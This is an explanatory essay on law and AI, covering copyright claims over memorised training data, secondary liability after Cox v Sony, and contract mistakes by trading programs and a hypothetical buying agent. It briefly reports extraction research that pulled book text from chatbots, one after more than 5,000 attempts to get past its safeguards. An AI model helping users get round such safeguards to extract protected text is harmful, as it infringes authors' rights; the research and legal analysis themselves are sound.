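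Whether the developer should have run the test depends on what reasonable care requires. Each experiment by Cooper and colleagues took one chip about three hours on average, so a company that can afford to train a large model could check a few thousand popular books. It could also remove duplicates from its training data, which tends to reduce memorisation. A developer might be wilfully blind if it avoids testing because it fears the results, but only about books it already believes the model has very probably memorised. It could believe this about *Harry Potter*, but not about most obscure novels.

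On 9 September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI of their results, and three of the four acknowledged the message. The team found 90 days later that its method still worked on some of the systems. A company warned in this way can't easily claim that it had no reason to know its model could reproduce the books in question. In an American civil case, this would mainly affect the size of the damages.

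### Whether the model contains a copy

Two European courts gave apparently opposite answers to this question within a week of each other in November 2025.

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich over song lyrics. The Regional Court found that two OpenAI models, 4 and 4o, contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court thought it irrelevant that the models stored the lyrics as probability values rather than ordinary text. The court relied partly on the measure described above. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes a passage describing the probabilities of tokens in memorised lyrics as "often close to 100%".

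OpenAI invoked German law's exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them automatically. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to the lyrics that stayed in the model. The court also treated the lyrics ChatGPT showed users as a separate reproduction.

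In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose model Stable Diffusion generates pictures from text. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its main copyright claims. It had no evidence that the training happened in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the allegedly infringing pictures. Getty's remaining claim relied on a rule against importing or distributing an article that the defendant "knew or had reason to believe" was an infringing copy. Judge Joanna Smith rejected it in the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025). She held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy of the work at some point, and that the model's parameters never had.

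The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had evidence that the models could reproduce its lyrics. Getty did not claim that Stable Diffusion stored any of its pictures, and there was no evidence that the model had memorised one. Getty argued instead that the parameters counted as an infringing copy because Stability had made unauthorised copies of Getty's pictures to produce them. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can sometimes memorise an image. One pointed out that a dataset used in training was about 220 terabytes, while the finished parameters took up only 3.44 gigabytes, around 60,000 times less. The model could not have stored everything, but it could have stored a few pictures. A British court could therefore agree with Smith about the law and still rule against a developer whose model had demonstrably memorised a work.

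The two theories also differ on what knowledge is relevant. On Getty's theory, the relevant fact was how Stability had trained the model, which Stability already knew. In case she was wrong about the law, Smith went through the evidence. Staff knew that stock photos were protected by copyright, that the training pictures had been taken from the web without the owners' consent, and that some had Getty watermarks. An internal email from February 2023 said that none of the models then in development could be released, because of problems that included copyright. On the Munich court's theory, the relevant fact is what the model has memorised, which a developer may not know without testing for it.

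Both cases went to appeal. In *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), a short High Court of Justice ruling that December, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had previously considered what "infringing copy" means for an AI model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour again on 31 July 2026, this time against the music generator Suno. That judgment was not final either. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, says the Suno case concerned six well-known songs, including "Mambo No. 5", and that Suno admitted using at least one of them, "Forever Young", during development.

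Scholars are just as divided. Cooper and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that if a model can generate a long passage, the passage must be encoded in its parameters, and they argue that some models could legally be copies of some books. In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) accept that the information is there but deny that this is enough to make the model a copy. They compare it to an encrypted file that nobody has the key to, which arguably isn't a copy even though it contains all the information. They also point out that extraction studies often supply text from the book they are trying to recover. This is a good objection to treating every successful 50-token test as proof of a legal copy. It is much less convincing for the Harry Potter experiment, where the "key" was the first few characters of the book.

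### Where the comparison with a composer breaks down

Haviv and colleagues also draw a comparison with brain scans, which scientists can use to partly reconstruct a picture that someone has seen. This doesn't mean the brain contains a copy of the picture in the legal sense. Similarly, Harrison infringed copyright by releasing a song that reproduced "He's So Fine", and nobody suggested that remembering it was an infringement. If models were treated like composers, storing a text would be harmless and only the output would matter.

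But a developer can distribute a model's parameters to anyone, which Harrison couldn't do with his memory. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B about 105,000 times in May 2025. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads since its release, each of which might count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*. Even so, they think it would be bad policy to treat open-weight models more harshly than models that companies keep on their own servers. They point out that courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could mean the model itself.

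Unlike a composer, a company that runs its own chatbot can compare each answer with a list of protected texts and block close matches. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* notes that the court recognised how hard it is to remove text from a trained model, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements. Filters are less useful for open-weight models, because people who download them can change the software. Developers of these models have to deal with memorisation during training, or accept that some users will be able to extract the memorised text.

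The biggest difference from Harrison's case is that a chatbot's user may ask for a particular book by name, whereas nobody asked Harrison for the Chiffons' song. In the Getty case, Stability argued that users control what its model produces. Smith considered this argument only in relation to trade marks, which were at issue because Getty watermarks had appeared in some generated pictures. She disagreed with Stability because users choose the prompt but don't control what the model was trained on or how the company filters its output. She also found that Stability had more control over pictures generated through its own services than over those made by people who had downloaded the model.

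The Munich court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics its chatbot produced. An adviser to the EU's top court thinks Google might also be responsible for infringing text from Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. American law may favour developers more, because direct infringement requires more than owning a machine that others use to make illegal copies. Haviv and colleagues therefore emphasise how the user starts the process and how much of the original text the prompt contains.

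Cooper and colleagues sensibly suggest that the case against the developer is strongest when a simple prompt produces the protected text and weakens as the user has to work harder to get it. By that standard, Google and xAI would bear more responsibility in the Harry Potter experiment than OpenAI, whose model produced one chapter after more than 5,000 attempts to get past its safeguards. A user who goes to that much trouble knows what they are copying. To hold OpenAI liable for that copying as well, a court would probably have to use secondary liability, the rules on helping or causing someone else's wrong.

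## Knowing that others will misuse a service: Cox v. Sony

For decades, American courts could hold a company liable for its customers' copyright infringement if it knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026). A company is now liable for its customers' infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way, and knowing that customers do so is not enough. Cox is an internet provider, but the same rule applies to an AI developer whose users infringe.

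### What Cox knew

Cox provides internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies used a firm, MarkMonitor, to find people who were sharing songs illegally. Its software traced each upload or download to an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and MarkMonitor then notified the internet provider. Over about two years, it sent Cox 163,148 notices, more than 200 a day.

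Cox warned a subscriber after the second infringement notice. If more notices arrived, it cut off access until the subscriber responded to the warning, and after further notices, until they phoned the company. After 13 notices it could close the account. It closed only 32 accounts for infringement during the period in dispute, compared with hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. Sony quoted Cox employees who were frustrated with the notices and preferred to protect subscription revenue. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

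A Virginia jury found Cox liable for infringement of 10,017 copyrighted works and found the infringement wilful. It awarded $1 billion, or about $100,000 per work. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the damages and part of the verdict because Cox had not profited directly from the infringement. But it upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the infringement, reasoning that supplying a product to someone you know will use it to infringe is culpable enough for contributory liability.

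Cox could tell from a notice which connection someone had used to download the songs, but not who that person was, because a whole family, coffee shop or college dormitory may share one connection.

### The older rule

The US Copyright Act does not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so judges drew on other areas of law to create two kinds of secondary liability. A company is vicariously liable if it can control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it doesn't know the infringement is happening. Contributory liability applies to those who help or encourage the infringer, and knowledge mattered a great deal in those cases.

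The usual test came from *Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management*, a 1971 Second Circuit case. Columbia Artists helped local groups put on concerts, knowing that nobody would get a licence for some of the music. The court held that a defendant is liable if it knows of the infringement and induces, causes or materially contributes to it. Mondaq's *Is Material Contribution to Another's Infringement Enough to Establish Liability* describes how the Fifth Circuit applied the same test to Grande, another internet provider that had declined to ban subscribers accused of piracy.

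Courts disagreed about how much the defendant had to know. In New York, constructive knowledge was enough, so a company could be liable for infringement it merely had reason to know about. In California, plaintiffs had to show actual knowledge or wilful blindness, according to *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (Lee, 2026), a ruling in a lawsuit against Meta.

The Supreme Court had been more cautious in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Sony was the defendant in that case, accused of helping infringers because people could use its Betamax video recorder to copy films and sell them. But they could also record a programme to watch later, which the Court considered lawful. Because the machine was capable of substantial noninfringing uses, the Court held that selling it to the public was not contributory infringement. It added that no copyright precedent supported liability based only on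 constructive knowledge that customers might make illegal copies.

*MGM v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software, which also had lawful uses. This time the Court held that a jury could find the software's distributors liable. They had advertised to people who used earlier piracy services, had not built filters, and earned more as use of the software grew. Together, these facts were evidence that they wanted their users to infringe. The Court noted that the missing filters alone would not have been enough.

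*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) raised the same problem outside copyright law. Relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter and other platforms for aiding and abetting the attack. The platforms allegedly knew that ISIS used them to recruit members and raise money, and their algorithms recommended ISIS posts to users. The Court unanimously ruled for the platforms. Aiding and abetting requires someone to participate consciously and culpably in a wrong to help it succeed, and the platforms had given ISIS no special treatment.

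None of these decisions settled whether *Sony* and *Grokster* covered all the grounds for contributory liability or were only two examples. If they were only examples, a court could still hold a company liable for helping people it knew were infringing.

### The holding of March 25, 2026

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, treated them as a complete list. A provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

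1. **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts, such as advertising the service as a way to infringe.
2. **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Cox had neither tailored its service to infringement nor induced it. People use internet access for many lawful purposes, and Cox had discouraged infringement with warnings, suspensions and cancellations. Thomas wrote that the Court had repeatedly refused to base contributory liability on knowledge alone, starting with a 1911 case about a film company. That company was liable because it had advertised its films for an infringing use.

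This puts the required mental state close to the top of the ladder. A company can be practically certain that many of its customers will infringe and still lack the necessary intent. Proving wilful blindness would not help the copyright owner, since under *Global-Tech* it only substitutes for knowledge. Evidence that a service is tailored to infringement, by contrast, concerns the service itself and what people can do with it. A court can infer intent from a product that has no other use, even without a written admission.

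Sony objected, citing the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that protects internet providers from some secondary liability if they have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances. It argued that Congress would have had no reason to offer that protection if a provider that kept serving known infringers was never liable. Thomas answered that the law only creates defences, and that it expressly provides that a provider's failure to qualify for them must not count against its argument that it did nothing wrong.

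### Sotomayor's alternative

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule was much too narrow. In *Grokster*, the Court had expressly left open other forms of fault-based liability from the common law, the rules judges have developed case by case. She would have kept liability for aiding and abetting.

That also requires intent, but Sotomayor used the word more broadly. In tort law, people who act while substantially certain of a result can be treated as if they wanted it. Her example is someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody. A court could find that this person intended to help with the shooting, even if they would have preferred nobody to get hurt.

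However, the knowledge has to be specific. Sotomayor relied on a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. The manufacturers knew that some dealers were selling guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which ones. Without that knowledge, a plaintiff needs evidence of "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance". Similarly, after three notices about one house, Cox might be substantially certain that someone would use the connection to infringe again, but it would not know whether that person was a parent, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. It knew even less about connections it sold to smaller internet providers with thousands of customers.

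The argument is stronger for the smaller providers than for the household. Someone who gives a gun to a family of four, certain that one of them will shoot a neighbour, is hardly less to blame for not knowing which one. With an internet connection, it seems more important that the rest of the family would use it lawfully than that the provider doesn't know who would misuse it.

The two approaches lead to different results when a provider knows exactly who the infringer is. Sotomayor imagines a customer who tells a shop that he needs a new connection because his last provider cut him off after years of piracy. The new provider can sell him one without any risk of contributory liability under the majority's rule, but under Sotomayor's approach a jury might find that it intended to help him infringe.

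AI developers are more likely than internet providers to be in that second position. A person using a commercial image generator typically logs in and types a request, and the company's computers produce the picture, so the company can keep a record of the account, the request and the picture. If it reviewed an account and found someone making hundreds of pictures of a film character to sell on T-shirts, it would know who was infringing, how, and with which pictures. Sotomayor's reason for clearing Cox would not apply. She might still clear a company that knew only that some of its millions of users were infringing in this way.

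### Who infringes when a user asks for a picture

*Cox* is about liability for someone else's infringement, so how much it helps a developer depends on who infringed. If a user asks an image generator for a picture of Darth Vader and the result is close enough to the films to infringe, a court could decide that the user made the infringing copy, that the developer did, or that both did.

If only the user infringed, the developer is in much the same position as Cox. An image generator has many lawful uses, so the film studio would have to prove inducement. A letter listing thousands of infringing pictures would show that the developer knew about them, but not that it had encouraged anyone to make them. This rule would help Midjourney, an image-generation company that Disney and other studios are suing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright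 Litigation*, Midjourney says that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. Under the older rule, each notice could have given Midjourney the knowledge needed to make it liable.

The studio could still try vicarious liability, which *Cox* did not change. A developer that can filter its model's output has far more control over infringement than an internet provider does. But making the picture for private use may be fair use, as recording a programme to watch later was in 1984. If it is, there is no infringement for the developer to contribute to.

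If the developer is the infringer, *Cox* is irrelevant. Like Harrison, the developer would be liable without knowing about the copying, even for a picture that none of its employees had seen.

If the user and the developer are both infringers, the studio can sue the developer directly for making the picture, and *Cox* removes only an additional claim over the same picture. *Cox* would help the developer more with what the user does afterwards. If the user prints Darth Vader on T-shirts and sells them, the developer has not made or sold any T-shirts, so it could be liable for those sales only as a secondary infringer. Knowing about the business would not be enough to make it a contributory infringer.

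### Contributory claims against AI companies since the ruling

The clearest effect has been on the news organisations suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. They argued that chatbot users infringed copyright by receiving copies of articles, and that the companies contributed to this infringement. Judge Sidney Stein let the claim proceed in April 2025. MLex's *News outlets' examples of alleged infringement sustain copyright claims, US judge finds* (2025) reports that the New York Times submitted more than 100 pages of examples. The companies replied that they did not know of any infringement by users, but in the Second Circuit it was enough that they had reason to investigate, as the National Law Review explains. Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025) notes that the complaints cited "widely publicized" instances of infringement. In December 2025, Stein also refused to dismiss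 a contributory infringement claim by Ziff Davis, an online publisher, in *Opinion and Order* (Stein, 2025).

Three months later, *Cox* removed the basis for these claims. OpenAI asked for judgment on 11 June 2026 (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). Two weeks later, the Times gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI, according to *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog about AI copyright lawsuits. The Times tried to keep a claim against Microsoft by adding the two theories the Supreme Court had left open.

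Stein refused on 6 August. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his order, which dismissed the old claims permanently and found no good reason for adding new ones so late. The Times could have alleged inducement or a tailored service from the start, and letting it switch would have required gathering new evidence about Microsoft's intent. Stein therefore never decided whether either company had encouraged users to infringe. He also left Ziff Davis free to refile its claims about some newer models, including GPT-5. Another group of news publishers, Advance Local, had already dropped its contributory claims in July, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (2026).

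The news organisations still have their main claim, that OpenAI itself infringed by copying their articles to train its models. The parties dispute whether that copying was fair use. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein was due to consider the question after approving 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November.

Authors suing in the same litigation refused to drop their contributory claim against Microsoft. They allege that Microsoft's customer, OpenAI, infringed copyright and that Microsoft built it a "bespoke" and "tailored" supercomputer. In a brief that September, Microsoft (2026) answered that it had tailored the machine to training language models, which is possible without infringing anything. The authors' own complaint says OpenAI could have used licensed or public-domain books. Microsoft seems to have the better argument under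 *Cox*, since a computer that can train a model on such books has a substantial lawful use.

Copyright owners have done better when they could point to advertising. MiniMax, a Chinese company, marketed its Hailuo AI service as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". It promoted the service with generated pictures and videos of characters owned by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., and paid Instagram users to do the same. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney's copyright claims* (2026) reports that one of the defendants cited *Cox* less than three weeks after the ruling. The judge still let the contributory claim proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), he thought the targeted advertising could amount to inducement. The studios had also sent MiniMax a letter about the infringement, which it allegedly ignored,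 but under *Cox* the letter alone would not have been enough. The direct claim survived as well, so the judge did not yet have to decide whether the user or the developer was the direct infringer.

Midjourney argued in July 2026 that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to create it, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026). The studios responded that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement, as Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports. Midjourney replied that such claims require "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement and that it was not responsible for third parties' actions, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). If the court agrees with Midjourney, two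 companies offering similar products could face different liability because of how they marketed them.

Other plaintiffs have relied on the idea of a tailored service. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued over a toolkit for building language models. The toolkit had plenty of lawful uses, so they focused on a few of its scripts, which downloaded and prepared the Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) explains that the judge found it plausible that these scripts had no lawful use. Such cases may depend on how narrowly a court defines the service. NVIDIA may be able to show that even the scripts had a legitimate purpose, because the Pile also contains Wikipedia articles.

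In the Meta case, the alleged infringers were Meta's own employees. The owners of a collection of adult films say the company downloaded at least 2,396 of them through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to train its models. Lee wrote that providing servers and internet accounts would not be enough under *Cox*. But the plaintiffs also alleged that Meta set up an algorithm and private servers for the downloads, which could count as inducement.

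Lee had applied a lower standard eight months earlier. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reports that she let publishers pursue a contributory claim because they had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to get song lyrics. That allegation alone would no longer be enough. Every claim that has survived since *Cox* did so at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so no court has yet found any of these companies liable under the new rule.

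### Whether the ruling rewards indifference

Sotomayor's main practical objection was that providers no longer have a reason to care about infringement. Cox's lawyer agreed at the hearing that knowledge alone would not make the company liable, and that the protection Congress offered in 1998 would no longer have any effect. Cox could now stop sending warnings to its customers. A company saves money if it throws away every notice unread. Copyright owners then have to pursue individual infringers, which Thomas acknowledged does little to stop online piracy.

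Some judges may resist this. Six days after the ruling, a California court let a photographer proceed with his claim that Twitter, by then renamed X, had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures. The court pointed out that Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit concludes that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. This is hard to reconcile with Thomas's opinion, which says that knowledge and "insufficient action" cannot be enough for liability on their own. Ignoring notices is insufficient action, but it does not amount to encouraging infringement.

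The reply to Sotomayor is that a knowledge rule would punish people who had done nothing wrong. Notices are accusations, usually generated by software, that no court has checked. A provider that risks damages of $100,000 per song has little reason to keep an accused customer for the sake of a monthly bill, and the easiest way to avoid the risk is to disconnect customers after a few notices. That would cut off the rest of the household too. Some of Cox's connections serve hospitals, military bases and university housing, where thousands of people could lose internet access because of one person's downloads.

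This is a good argument for protecting internet providers, but a weaker one for protecting AI developers, who can refuse to generate one picture without closing anyone's account. A knowledge rule would still lead cautious developers to block a lot of lawful requests, because filters can't reliably distinguish a parody from a copy or detect whether a user has a licence. But being unable to generate a picture of Darth Vader is much less serious than losing internet access.

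The Court could have chosen a narrower rule, under which a company that is notified of a specific infringement must stop it if it can do so without cutting off lawful users. Cox would probably have won under that rule too, because its main option was to switch off the connection. A company whose image generator kept producing the same character after the character's owner complained would probably have lost.

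## Whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract: Quoine v. B2C2

In *Cox*, people at the company knew about the infringement notices, so the courts only had to decide whether that knowledge was enough. In *Quoine v. B2C2*, a Singapore case about cryptocurrency, two computer programs made a set of contracts around midnight, and nobody on either side found out until the next morning. The outcome still depended on what one side knew about the other's mistake, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and at what time. They disagreed about both.

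### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran an exchange where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its Quoter program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's orders. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the Quoter, which stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no error message because the setting for them was off.

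Over the next six days, the existing orders gradually ran out. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange's software used the few remaining orders to estimate the cost of repaying the loans, and flagged that both customers might be unable to repay. It then automatically bought ether for them at the best available price.

That price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on Quoine's exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed almost all of the software, had realised that there might be too few orders for this to work, so he had added a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether. The market price at the time of the trades was about 0.04 bitcoins. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoins, for 3,092 bitcoins. Pulsar owned only about 13.5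 bitcoins, but the exchange sold 3,000 on its behalf.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, pointing to a term in the exchange's user agreement that made completed orders "irreversible".

### Why the other side's knowledge matters

A mistake does not usually let someone out of a contract. If a seller quotes a price per pound but meant a price per piece, a buyer who reasonably takes the offer at face value can hold the seller to it. Contracts would be of little use if either party could escape by later saying they meant something else. But a buyer who knows the seller used the wrong word is not taking the offer at face value, so the courts will not enforce the bargain. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake, because only one party is mistaken.

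Singapore has two versions of the rule. At common law, the contract is void if the other party had actual knowledge of the mistake. In equity, which is a more flexible body of judge-made law, constructive knowledge can be enough, but the other party must also have behaved unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, which means it stands until a court sets it aside. A court can refuse if setting the contract aside would harm an innocent third party.

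At common law, the mistake must also concern a term of the contract. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats after getting a sample, then rejected them because they were new rather than old. The judges explained that the seller could hold the trainer to the sale even if he knew the trainer wrongly believed the oats were old, but not if he knew the trainer thought the contract promised old oats.

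### The programmer's knowledge

In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), Quoine asked the Singapore International Commercial Court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange and to consider what they would have known there. Judge Simon Thorley refused because the traders had chosen to deal through computers. He reasoned that the relevant knowledge for trading software is what the programmer knew when writing the relevant part of the code, because the programmer determined what the software would do. He contrasted this with a kitchen blender, where the relevant knowledge is that of the person who puts in the ingredients and uses it.

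Thorley limited this rule to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. He expected the law to develop further for a computer that might be said to have "a mind of its own".

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal accepted the trial judge's rule but extended the period in which knowledge counts to the moment the programs made the contract. They also included the knowledge of the person running the program. Otherwise, B2C2 could have noticed the fault on 18 April, left its software running to exploit it, and still claimed ignorance.

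Two legal scholars, Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, had objected that a programmer would have to predict the future to know about a mistake that hadn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer only has to know about the type of mistake. The question was whether Boonen knew, or had reason to know, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of this.

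Thorley had found that Boonen did not know and was not trying to. Boonen had lowered the price twice, from "a very high number" to 50 bitcoins and then to 10. He chose 10 mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in very unusual market conditions. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely and had not considered in detail how one might happen. Thorley called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the fault before the trades.

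The majority also thought that the buyers had not been mistaken about a term of the contract. Both programs had worked as designed, and the buyers' only mistake was to assume that the exchange would function properly. Quoine had therefore broken its contract with B2C2 and was liable for damages. It did not have to hand back the bitcoins themselves, because their price had risen so much that Thorley thought this would be too harsh.

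The majority did not apply its own test very consistently. It said Boonen did not need to foresee the details of the mistake, but then cleared him partly because he could not have foreseen the "perfect storm" that began with the Quoter. A programmer doesn't have to predict a password error to suspect that only a broken market would produce a buyer at such a price. Thorley's finding that Boonen had not ruled out a genuine sale is a better reason for the result.

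### Lord Mance's dissent

At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen sent Quoine an email with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave it little weight because he wrote it after the programs had made the contracts. They thought that, if anything, it showed he had not planned for such an event. Lord Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, considered it the key document in the case.

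Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Such a trader would obviously have seen the error, since Boonen recognised it almost as soon as he saw the trades. Computers, in Mance's phrase, are "outworkers, not overlords", and using one should not commit a trader to a deal that everyone can see is a mistake.

Mance's imaginary trader has facts that no real person had seen yet. B2C2's staff had no information about the trades at midnight, so this is not quite constructive knowledge. Mance thought it was justified because human traders would normally have those facts when they made a deal. The majority ignored the state of the market at the time of the trades, which is usually the best evidence of whether someone recognised a mistake. They also required Boonen to have known in advance that every possible sale at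 his price would be an error, which a programmer can rarely know.

Mance agreed that the mistake did not fit the common law rule, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity. Cancelling trades can be difficult in a fast market. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoins on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Nobody argued that these resales should prevent the cancellation, but in another case they might.

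The majority's best argument is that the traders had agreed to let programs deal for them without a final check, when they could have reserved a right to review the trades. Quoine had posted a warning that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. Mance replied that people could use contract terms to deal with most mistakes, yet courts still help those who haven't. On these facts he seems right, because B2C2 would otherwise keep a huge windfall that it had immediately recognised as an error. His test would be much harder to apply to a sale at twice the market price.

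### An agent whose purchases nobody planned

Suppose a chain of cafés uses a language-model agent to buy coffee. One company developed the model, another built the purchasing service, and the chain told the agent to find the lowest price. A supplier's website lists sacks at $4 instead of $400. The agent orders 1,000 of them overnight, and nobody at the chain finds out until the supplier has accepted the order.

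Under the majority's rule, it is unclear who counts as the programmer. The developer's engineers trained the model but knew nothing about this supplier. The deployer wrote the agent's standing instructions and may have learned from other clients that the agent tends to buy mispriced goods. The chain's manager knew what coffee costs but not what the agent had ordered. The majority would also consider what the person running the program knew, but this helps the supplier only if that person noticed the error in time. So the chain could keep the coffee, even though any of its human buyers would have spotted the mistake.

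Cheong and Zou (2025), in *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting*, argue that the rule is harder to apply to machine-learning systems because their behaviour may not trace back to anything a programmer intended. Often neither the programmers nor the users of such a system can explain why it produced a particular output.

The distinction between deterministic and other programs doesn't help much here. A deployer could in principle make the software deterministic by setting it to pick the model's most probable word every time, but the deployer still couldn't list in advance what the agent would buy. Boonen's knowledge was useful evidence because he had chosen the price of 10 bitcoins himself, whereas nobody chose to order 1,000 sacks of coffee.

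Some scholars would focus instead on the company that makes the contract. Cheong and Zou describe Harsimar Dhanoa's proposal to treat the programmer more like a lawyer acting for a client, so that the client's knowledge counts. This makes sense for a company that buys a ready-made tool and decides how to use it, but it doesn't help when the company didn't know about the purchase either. Vincent Ooi would leave the risk of a software failure with the company using the software, unless it would be unreasonable for the other side to exploit an obvious mistake.

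Mance's test has a similar effect and avoids choosing between the developer, the deployer and the user. Any coffee buyer who saw the order would recognise the error, so the supplier could cancel the order. But an agent might negotiate a long supply contract with hundreds of interdependent prices and discounts. A reasonable buyer might not notice an error in it, while an agent that had read all the supplier's earlier contracts might have enough information to detect one.

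### What law reformers have done

The Law Commission's *Smart contracts* concluded in 2021 that existing law in England and Wales could support agreements that computer programs carry out automatically. In its note on that advice, the law firm Burges Salmon cited the Singapore case as an example of a court looking to the programmer of a deterministic algorithm.

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, went further in 2024 with a model law that countries can adopt. Unless the parties agree otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, even if the result was unexpected. The café chain would therefore be the buyer. The drafters considered a rule on how to determine the user's state of mind, perhaps from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation, but they left this to judges.

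However, an optional article deals with unexpected actions. One party cannot rely on what the other party's system did if:

1. the other party could not reasonably have expected it, and
2. the party relying on it knew, or should have known, that the other party did not expect it.

If the supplier's software had set the $4 price, the supplier could use this article against the chain. The article might well also help the buyers in the Singapore case, but a court would have to decide the time at which to judge B2C2's knowledge. B2C2 did not know about the error when the programs traded, but it did by the time it insisted on keeping the bitcoins. UNCITRAL's guide says to assess the first condition at the time of the action, but gives no time for the second.

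Businesses can also settle some of these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026). The Institute had not approved them as of May.

### Whether the program itself knew

UNCITRAL's guide treats automated systems as tools with no will or mind of their own. Chopra and White (2011), in *A legal theory for autonomous artificial agents*, give an account on which a program can know things anyway. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, lists its four conditions. An artificial agent knows a fact if and only if:

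1. the fact is true,
2. the agent has ready access to the information,
3. the agent can use the information to do its job, and
4. the agent got the information through a reliable process, and not by a fluke.

Amazon's website, for example, knows a customer's address if the address is correct, the software recorded it properly, and the site can easily retrieve it and use it to send books. If finding the address took an impossibly long computation, the site would not know it.

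By this standard, B2C2's program knew that Quoine's exchange had too few usable orders, because the exchange supplied that information and the program used it to switch to the fallback price. It is much less clear that the program knew the price was abnormal. B2C2 had connections to 15 exchanges, but the part of the program that supplied the fallback price used only orders on Quoine's. Nothing suggests that the program had, or could have used, information about what the buyers believed. It therefore did not know about their mistake, and B2C2 would probably still have won at common law.

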